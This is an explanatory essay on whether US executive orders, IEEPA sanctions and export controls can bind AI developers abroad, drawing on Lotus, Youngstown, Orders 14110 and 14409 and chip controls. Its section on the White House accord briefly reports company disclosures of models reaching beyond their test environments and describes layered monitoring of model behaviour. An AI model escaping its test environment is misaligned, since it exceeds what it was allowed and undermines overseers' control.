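# Why a US executive order on AI cannot bind developers abroad, and what that means for AI safety

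## When can one country's law apply to someone in another?

Jurisdiction is the legal term for a state's authority over people, property and events. It is mostly territorial. A government makes rules for the country it governs, and its courts and police work there. A rule is extraterritorial if it applies to people or conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. Such rules are common. States use them against cartels, terrorists and drug traffickers. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, finds that their use is growing.

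Artificial intelligence raises this question because the developer (the organisation that trains a model) may be in one country, its servers in another and its users around the world. A US executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies, and it needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. Whether measures taken under such an order can apply to a developer in Paris or Hangzhou depends on both US law and limits that apply to every state. Those limits come mainly from customary international law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

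### Making rules, hearing cases and compelling obedience

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for someone. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law to a person or thing, mostly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel people to comply, or to punish them if they do not. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes these definitions from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of US judges, practising lawyers and scholars. Each power has different limits, and a state may well have jurisdiction to prescribe without being able to enforce.

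The EU's AI Act is an example of prescribing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer in California can therefore fall under the Act without opening an office in Europe.

A current Canadian case concerns jurisdiction to adjudicate. In November 2024 several news organisations, including the Toronto Star and the Globe and Mail, sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that it is not in Ontario, does no business there, and did its web crawling and training elsewhere, according to iNFOnews' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cleared to go ahead in Ontario*. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice decided to hear the case anyway. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, writes that the court relied on three connections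 to Ontario. Some of the OpenAI companies carried on business there, the publishers had an arguable case that some of those companies infringed copyright there, and the parties had entered into relevant contracts there. The court kept six OpenAI entities in the case and released four whose involvement nobody had established, according to Belmore Law's *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*. In November 2026 the province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) by The Canadian Press, which is one of the plaintiffs.

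A court may have the power to hear a case even if its country's law does not cover what the defendant did. On 24 November 2026, eleven days after the Ontario appeal ruling, Canada's Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta because the copying and training behind Meta's Llama models had happened in the United States. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The question therefore remains open in Canada. The publishers in the Ontario case had to meet a lower standard, because at that stage they needed only an arguable case that some of the infringement took place in the province.

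Enforcement would come last. If the publishers won damages, officers in Ontario could seize money or equipment that OpenAI keeps in the province, but not what it keeps in San Francisco. To collect in the US, the publishers would have to ask a US court to recognise and enforce the judgment. A regulator that wanted to search a developer's offices or impound the servers that hold a model would face the same territorial limit.

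### The Lotus judgment

The leading case on this question concerns a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. The Lotus reached Constantinople the next day. On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice.

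France argued that Turkey had to show a rule allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the court agreed with Turkey, on its president's casting vote. The judges held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. But they also held that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to deal, on their own soil, with things people did abroad. They treated the Turkish ship where the deaths occurred as equivalent to Turkish territory, so Turkey could regard the offence as committed at home even though Demons was on a French ship.

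The place of the arrest matters more than the place of the collision in determining how far a national rule reaches. Turkey sent no police to France. According to France, the prosecution rested on an article of the Turkish penal code that covered foreigners who harmed Turkish subjects abroad, but only if they were arrested in Turkey. If the Lotus had turned back to Marseille, Turkey would have had no defendant, even with the same law and the same grievance.

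Lawyers today accept that a state may not enforce its law abroad, but they doubt that it may make rules for anyone, anywhere, unless a specific rule forbids it. Kamminga regards the ban on enforcement as uncontroversial, but finds that state practice does not support the broader freedom to make rules. The state needs a sufficient connection with the person or event. A state may act on another's territory if the other state consents. After the Bali bombings of 2002, for example, Indonesia let police from certain other countries in to investigate. States have also broken the ban. When Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation, but Israel still tried him.

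### Accepted grounds for rules about conduct abroad

States rely on a handful of recognised grounds to establish a sufficient connection, and territory is the simplest. A state may regulate whoever and whatever is inside its borders, so a foreign developer's data centre in Virginia comes under US law. Some territorial links are weak, however. Ryngaert asks whether a payment between two foreign parties gives the United States a genuine connection merely because it clears in dollars through a US bank, and has argued elsewhere that it does not. One could ask the same about a foreign developer whose only link to the United States is renting American computing power.

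Nationality is the oldest of the other grounds. A state may make rules for its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are, so a US developer stays under US jurisdiction even if it moves a training run to another country. The claim that a state may regulate foreigners abroad because they injured its nationals is more contentious, and states accept it mainly for crimes such as terrorism and torture.

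A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has "a substantial effect within its territory", according to the Restatement as quoted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a chapter of an open legal casebook. A US federal court stated the idea in 1945 in a case against an aluminium company. European governments long resisted such claims by the United States, but the EU, Germany and France have since used the same ground in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. This is probably the most useful ground for AI, since a model trained abroad can do damage at home. But states do not agree on its exact content, and it is unclear how it would apply if a stranger downloaded the model and used it to cause the damage.

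A state may also apply its law to foreigners who act abroad against its security or a few other basic interests. The Restatement's examples include espionage, counterfeiting the currency and falsifying official documents. The conduct has to be directed against the state, so this basis for jurisdiction fits a developer that builds a cyberweapon for use on a particular country much better than one that publishes a general-purpose model.

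Finally, any state may legislate against certain universal crimes, including genocide, war crimes, piracy, the slave trade and torture, even if it has no connection to the offender or the victim. Training an AI model, however dangerous, is not one of these crimes, and neither is drug trafficking, as H2O's *United States v. Yunis* points out.

Lawyers cannot apply these grounds mechanically. The grounds overlap, and in Kamminga's account states pick whichever suits their policies: the United States favours the effects ground, which generally helps its commercial policy, and distrusts universal jurisdiction, which foreign courts could use against US officials. States may also retaliate when they think another country has gone too far. The United Kingdom in 1980 and the EU in 1996 responded to US legislation with blocking statutes, which forbid compliance with certain foreign measures. A company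 subject to both a blocking statute and the foreign measure it targets cannot comply with both.

### The US position in the Restatement (Fourth)

The Restatement is the fullest account of how US lawyers see the matter, though it does not bind courts as a statute does. On enforcement, it follows the Lotus judgment. Under section 432, a state may enforce law in its own territory, but in another state's territory only with that state's consent. In the Restatement's notes, "enforce" covers arrests and seizures, as well as serving compulsory legal papers, taking witness statements and carrying out administrative investigations. On that reading, a US agency would need the host government's consent to send inspectors to investigate a foreign AI laboratory.

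A court may still give orders about things abroad. In June 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered Argentina to move its 51% stake in the oil company YPF from Argentina's central securities depository to an account in New York, and from there to its creditors, in part payment of a judgment of about $16.1 billion. The Argentine Republic (2025) reprinted section 432 and its notes when it appealed. The judge could make the order without anyone entering Argentina. The order's force depends on what the recipient stands to lose in the United States by ignoring it, so a party with nothing there has far less reason to comply.

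According to the Restatement, customary international law sets no general limit on the power of courts to hear cases, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), who were reporters, or lead drafters, of the relevant chapters, defend this position in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*. French courts will hear a case because the plaintiff is French, and US courts will hear one because someone handed the defendant the papers while he was passing through. Other governments dislike these practices and decline to enforce the resulting judgments, but they have not protested that the practices break international law. Ryngaert, among other scholars, disagrees with the Restatement. He argues that a court which takes a case with no real link to its country projects state power abroad much as a legislature does, and that international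 law at least potentially limits it. For a developer the practical difference may be small, because a judgment that no foreign court will recognise can be enforced only against assets in the country that issued it.

The Restatement allows a state to make rules only where it has a "genuine connection" to what it regulates. The previous edition, from 1987, also treated it as a rule of international law that a state must act reasonably, with regard to the interests of other states. The current edition makes reasonableness a principle for interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert concedes that too few states follow the older rule for it to count as customary international law, but he worries that judges who look for reasonableness in an act of Congress will favor American interests. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.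 If a statute unavoidably conflicts with international law, they apply the statute, and the United States is answerable to other states for the breach.

### Training, hosting and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The network makes predictions, and the training software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its next predictions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The final numbers are called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

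To run a trained model, someone loads its weights onto servers, which compute a reply to each request. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, stresses that the developer who trains a model is often a different party from the one who serves it, and that the user is a third. These parties can be in three different countries, in which case each government has a territorial claim on only one of them.

A closed model's weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or its licensed hosts, and customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The difference matters for jurisdiction because a closed model depends on a continuing service. A government with authority over the developer can order it to add a safeguard, turn away certain customers or switch the model off, and the order takes effect for users in every country at once.

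Publishing the weights ends that. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a penalty may deter its next release but won't take the published model out of circulation. Governments would have to enforce their rules against each person who holds a copy, perhaps in another country. As Ansari notes, fine-tuning (further training by someone else) can also remove the safeguards that the developer built into the model. Governments still have some influence over the companies that host open models, since many users will rent servers to run the largest ones, and cloud companies can apply their own controls. Those controls don't work once people run a model on their own machines.

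### Four example developers

Four imaginary developers stand for the main kinds of tie that a company can have with the United States.

- Developer A is a US company. Its ties are nationality and territory.
- Developer B is a foreign company with customers or assets in the United States. Its ties are commerce and property.
- Developer C is a foreign company that does no business in the United States but relies on US-controlled chips or cloud services. Its tie is supply.
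- Developer D is a foreign company with none of these ties. It publishes open weights, which people in the United States can download like anyone else.

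## What can a US executive order require, and of whom?

The argument that a US executive order cannot bind a developer abroad has four premises:

1. An executive order directs federal agencies.
2. It can burden private parties only through a power that a statute or the Constitution gives the president.
3. US statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.
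4. US agencies cannot enforce their rules on foreign soil.

Each premise is broadly correct but has exceptions. The biggest difficulty for the argument is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president badly hurt a foreign company even if the company has no duty to obey US law.

### Orders and the agencies that receive them

*Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, traces executive orders to George Washington, who asked his department heads for a clear account of their affairs. In 1957, a House committee wrote that such orders usually affect private individuals "only indirectly". A Congressional Research Service guide, also titled *Executive Orders*, calls this description widely accepted.

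The committee was describing usual practice, not a legal limit. No statute defines an executive order, and some orders have severely affected private people. Richards's examples include the 1942 order behind the internment of Japanese Americans. An agency that receives an order can also pass a burden on to companies. Whom an order can affect therefore depends on the power the president is using, not on whom the order is addressed to.

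Executive orders are also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke them, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated to the president. A developer that dislikes a duty imposed by an order can therefore hope that the duty will be removed.

### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before steelworkers were due to begin a national strike. The companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won in the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

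Justice Black, writing for the majority, held that the president's power to issue the order had to come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". No statute authorised the seizure. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It had found the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes. Truman could not rely on his role as commander in chief or on his general duty to execute the laws either. In Black's view he was making law, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

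Courts today usually start from Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in the same case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

An order requiring AI developers to obtain a federal licence, on the president's authority alone, would face the same objection as Truman's order. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that the courts would quickly stop such a scheme if it had no plausible basis in statute. This limit applies even to American developers, over whom the United States has every kind of jurisdiction. Presidents have some independent constitutional powers in foreign affairs, as Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged in a 2026 opinion on tariffs, but it is hard to see how those powers would allow a president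 to write safety rules for a private company in another country.

### Statutes that stop at the border

An order that gets its authority from a statute can reach no further than the statute does. By default, a statute applies only within the United States. This rule is called the presumption against extraterritoriality, and the Supreme Court restated it in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* in 2010. Judges justify it on the grounds that applying US law to conduct in other countries causes friction with them, and that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind when it legislates.

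In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test that federal courts have used ever since, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. A judge first asks whether Congress has "affirmatively and unmistakably" instructed that a statutory provision should apply to foreign conduct. If it has not, the judge identifies the provision's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

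The Supreme Court's decision in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) shows how demanding the test is. Hetronic, a US company that makes remote controls for construction equipment, sued six foreign parties, including a former distributor, for using its trademarks. A jury awarded it about $96 million for their worldwide use of the marks, and the trial judge barred them from using the marks in any country. The trademark statute covers "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", but the court decided that even this broad wording was not a clear enough instruction to apply the statute abroad. It then held that the relevant conduct was the use of the marks in commerce, so Hetronic could claim only for use within the United States. The US government had argued that the provisions focused on consumer confusion, which would have covered more foreign conduct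 because a product sold abroad can still confuse buyers at home.

The same reasoning could limit an AI statute. If Congress required anyone who trains a large model to test its safety, without saying where the rule applies, a court following *Abitron* would probably treat the training as the relevant conduct. The statute would then not cover a training run in Hangzhou, no matter how many Americans used the resulting model. Congress could avoid this by regulating the offer of a model to people in the United States, or by stating that the statute applies abroad, as it did in the main federal computer-crime statute, which expressly covers some computers in other countries.

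The presumption is therefore a default that Congress can override. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New (Old) Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* points out that the courts have also changed the presumption repeatedly, and that the reach of US statutes has changed with it.

### Enforcement without leaving home

The premise about foreign soil is the firmest of the four, because international law bans enforcement abroad. But another government may act for US officials. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of US prosecutors, who accused her of misleading a bank about the company's business in Iran. Such help depends on where a person travels. The same request to China would have failed, because China does not extradite its own citizens.

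The United States can also go after whatever a foreign company keeps or needs in America, and sanctions do this on a large scale.

### Sanctions under the emergency powers act

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section then allows the president to investigate, block, regulate or prohibit a wide range of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. The power covers only persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

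Those words limit whom the president can command, but an order can still harm people outside that group. Suppose an order imposed sanctions on a foreign AI laboratory. American banks would have to freeze its accounts, American cloud companies would have to close its subscriptions, and American customers would have to stop paying it. The order would not require the laboratory itself to do anything, and the laboratory could keep training models if it could manage without those banks, cloud companies and customers.

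Presidents have used the statute this way for decades. A 1995 order prohibited transactions with people who threatened to disrupt the Middle East peace process, and a 2001 order blocked diamond imports from the insurgents in Sierra Leone. Both orders placed the immediate duty on people under US jurisdiction.

Foreigners can break the rules too, because the statute makes it unlawful to "cause a violation". A foreign company that sends a forbidden payment through New York may be liable because it made an American bank handle the money. The civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate violations are crimes. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving dollars through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. US prosecutors could put pressure on the bank without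 raiding its offices in Paris, because they knew a bank of that size could not do without dollars.

Some sanctions, known as secondary sanctions, also threaten to cut foreign companies off from the United States if they deal with the target, even when no American takes part. This threat too works only on companies that want American business.

A president could try to use sanctions as something like a safety rule. The order would sanction a foreign developer whose models seemed to pose an extraordinary threat, and the government would offer to lift the sanctions if the developer accepted testing. This might be as effective as a direct command for a company with large American interests. But it would be crude, because the president would need to declare an emergency and the only penalty would be exclusion.

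Under an exception that could matter for AI, the president may not use the statute to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress had in mind things such as publications, films and compact disks, but a developer could argue that the weights of an open model are also information in this sense. In 2020 two federal district courts relied on the exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. Whether the exception covers model weights is an open question, and the answer matters a good deal to developers that publish their models free of charge.

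### What the tariff ruling left of the statute

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the statute's words "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that no earlier president had read the statute as granting that power.

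The ruling does not restrict sanctions. Roberts contrasted tariffs with actions the statute does cover, "blocking imports, for example, or prohibiting transactions", and cited the 1995 and 2001 orders as examples. He declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports because the case did not require it.

The February 2026 tariff ruling may still matter for AI. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The other three thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. A sanctions order against a particular foreign laboratory looks about as secure as it did before the ruling. But a president who tried to create a general licensing system for AI models based on the word "regulate" would now have to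 explain how it differed from the tariffs.

### Order 14110 and the duty to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to agencies, but it also used a statute, the Defense Production Act, to require information from companies. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

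The order referred to "companies" without mentioning nationality. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry it out, with reports due every quarter. The rule would apply to "covered U.S. persons", which included US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals located in the United States.

Under that definition, an American developer would still have had to report a model it trained through a branch in another country, but a developer formed under French or Chinese law would not have had to report. International law would have allowed a broader definition, since a foreign company that rented a data centre in Virginia would have been using American territory. As worded, the proposal would not have covered that company unless it did the work through a US subsidiary.

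Biden's order dealt with foreign developers indirectly, through American cloud companies. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring those companies to report any foreign person who rented computing power to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule would have imposed no duty on the foreign developers themselves. The government would have learned of some foreign training runs but had no say over how the developers conducted them.

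Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department never finalized the reporting rule.

### Order 14409 and the voluntary review

Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, requires even less of developers. Nearly every sentence of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns a task to a named official. For example, the Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The order cites the Constitution and laws of the United States in general as its authority,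 but no particular statute.

Under a "voluntary framework", a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it helps the government choose. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

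One part of the order is aimed at "anyone", including foreigners. It tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the order creates no new crime. These prosecutions can reach people abroad only as far as statutes passed by Congress allow, and those statutes concern the person who carries out the attack. A developer doesn't commit an offence merely because someone misuses its model.

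Worry about foreign competitors, which the government could not bind, also led it to soften its request to American developers. Trump withdrew an earlier version of the order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared that it would hold back US companies in competition with Chinese models. Under that draft, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a note by the US law firm Arnold & Porter.

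#### A framework that nobody has published

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders know it only through the press. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms, and the framework expressly excludes open models that have already been released.

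People disagree about how voluntary this is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. It notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, and that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

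The Center for American Progress's objection is a persuasive account of the pressure on American developers, but it does not show that Order 14409 itself compels anyone. The pressure came from what the government could do to the companies with its other powers, and export controls rest on their own legislation. The objection is compatible with Just Security's legal point, because a request can be optional in law but very hard to refuse in practice if the recipient depends on whoever makes it.

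#### Why Chinese laboratories can ignore it

A Chinese laboratory has no legal duty to take part and is not under the same pressure. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues tell clients of the law firm Skadden that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. A Chinese laboratory has little prospect of any of these anyway. To take part, it would also have to let the NSA examine an unreleased model, which its own government might well forbid.

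An unnamed source told Axios that the framework works because companies want to be in the US government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy consultant, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Officials were still discussing separate restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

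The treatment of open models widens the gap in coverage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that many of the best open models are Chinese, so a framework that reviews closed models before release but not open ones mostly concerns American products. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, thought this could even help Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service raises the broader concern that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and Chinese developers were outside the framework from the beginning.

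### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models. Companies are to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor to check it again, and give an independent board committee responsibility for the whole process.

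The accord is not an executive order and creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms for the companies as "police yourselves" and notes that it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

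Trump signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Because such an order governs only the government's own usage, he also asked Congress to put the new term into law.

Mascellino reports that the accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The six companies also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards. Trump published the text, so the promises are public, and a company that breaks one might face a claim under consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive practices. But a developer that didn't sign made no such promise, and no foreign developer signed.

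### The orders applied to four developers

The table shows how three types of order would apply to the imaginary developers introduced earlier. The middle column assumes that the 2024 reporting rule had taken effect as proposed.

| Developer | Voluntary review, as in Order 14409 | Reporting duty, as in Order 14110 | Sanctions order under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: US company | May decline, but the government has other ways to press it | Must report, even if a foreign branch does the training | Must stop dealing with whoever the order names |
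| B: foreign company with US customers or assets | May decline, at some risk to its US business | Its US subsidiary must report if it does the training; the foreign parent need not | If named, loses its US customers and the use of its US assets |
| C: foreign company that relies on US chips or cloud services | Has little reason to join | Need not report, though its US cloud provider might have to report it under the separate cloud proposal | If named, loses its US suppliers |
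| D: foreign company with no US ties, which publishes open weights | Has no reason to join | Need not report | If named, loses almost nothing |

The accord would add nothing for B, C or D unless they chose to sign it.

Developer B has the most to lose of the foreign companies from an executive order, but how much depends on how much business it does in the United States. It will probably accept many conditions if American customers bring in half its revenue, but it may prefer to leave if they bring in two per cent. The effect on C depends on whether it can find chips and computing power elsewhere, and how soon.

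Developer D is the hard case. A sanctions order could forbid Americans to pay it, work for it or supply it, but D has no American customers, staff or suppliers. The president might also try to forbid Americans to download its models. D or, more likely, its American users would then invoke the exception for informational materials. Even if the government won, the order would bind only people within US jurisdiction, many of whom might already have downloaded the weights.

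## How do US export controls reach foreign companies?

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. They reach much further abroad than Order 14110 or Order 14409. A company in Taiwan may need the US government's permission to sell a chip to a company in China, even if no American takes part in the sale.

Congress authorized these controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). It applies "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", the kind of clear instruction that courts look for before they apply a US statute abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, called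 the Export Administration Regulations. Congress exempted BIS from the public consultation that agencies must usually hold before making rules, so the regulations can change at short notice.

### How control follows a product

US export controls apply to the item itself, so an American chip remains subject to them even after it has passed through several foreign owners. Each owner who sells it or puts it to a new use must check whether that step needs a licence. Many transactions don't, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

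Foreign-made goods can come under the regulations if they contain US parts or software. The general threshold is 25% of the product's value, and lawyers call a smaller share *de minimis*, meaning too small to count. Suppose a German company builds a $1 million machine with $200,000 worth of controlled American parts. The share is 20%, so the company can usually sell the machine to China without a licence from BIS. For Iran, North Korea and a few other countries the threshold is 10%, so the same machine would need a licence. For some sensitive goods, any controlled US content is enough to bring the product under the regulations.

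The foreign direct product rule can cover goods that contain no American parts. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also meets the test if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment, which includes testing machines, is a product of such technology. The item must also meet a second test, based on its destination or user. Makers of advanced chips depend on American machines and design software, so nearly every advanced chip in the world meets the product test.

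Applying US export controls to foreign companies is hard to fit into the accepted grounds for jurisdiction. A Taiwanese company selling a chip made in Taiwan is neither American nor in the United States. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on US technology. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and the United States dropped the measures within months. It would probably defend today's chip rules on national security grounds, but the European objection applies equally to them.

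### From Huawei to AI chips

BIS developed the modern version of the rule to restrict one company, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled items without a licence. Huawei kept buying chips of its own design from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, because those chips had too little US content for the controls to apply.

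In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022) explains a further change that August, which extended the rule to foreign-made items whenever a company with a particular footnote in its Entity List entry, such as Huawei, was a buyer, middleman or user. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei was one of its largest customers, because it could not manage without American machines and software.

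In October 2022 BIS went from targeting a single company to restricting a whole class of chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set controls on advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. It also required licences for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The package added two foreign direct product rules, according to a summary on JD Supra, and restricted how Americans could help chip production in China.

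A year later BIS extended the advanced chip rule to many countries besides China, as *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains. BIS also applied the rule worldwide to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Shenzhen company could no longer avoid the rule by taking delivery in Dubai. In December 2024 BIS created two more foreign direct product rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

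### The Entity List and why foreign firms comply

A committee of officials from several US departments decides who goes on the Entity List. Once a company is listed, everyone else, in any country, needs a licence to supply it with items covered by the regulations, and BIS often refuses to grant one. The listed company itself is not ordered to do anything. A listing is narrower than the sanctions a president can impose under IEEPA, because Americans may still buy from a listed company and its bank accounts stay open.

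Foreign suppliers' main reason to obey is that BIS can cut off their own supply of American goods. In April 2018 it banned US companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had lied to the agency while settling an earlier case about sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. To have the ban lifted, it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and let a compliance team chosen by BIS work inside the company for ten years.

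A foreign company may also have money or property in the United States that the government can take to satisfy a fine. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so an executive who takes part in one risks arrest when travelling abroad. "Knowledge" under the regulations includes having good reason to know, so a seller takes a risk by not asking who a customer is. A senior BIS official has said the agency will seek larger penalties when a seller ignored warning signs, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

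### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that would have applied these methods worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes chip exports under the rule as generally unrestricted for low-risk countries, effectively prohibited for embargoed countries, and limited in quantity for all other countries.

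The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Order 14110, but exempted open-weight models. In the summary of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS said the controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the rule aimed to give the most advanced US models and large clusters of chips to countries and companies willing to accept "safety and security mitigations". In practice, these were mainly measures to protect chips and weights from theft and diversion.

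Companies were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Several large US technology firms had complained that the limits would hurt American business, though some AI companies supported the limits. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it also deleted the entry for model weights from the control list.

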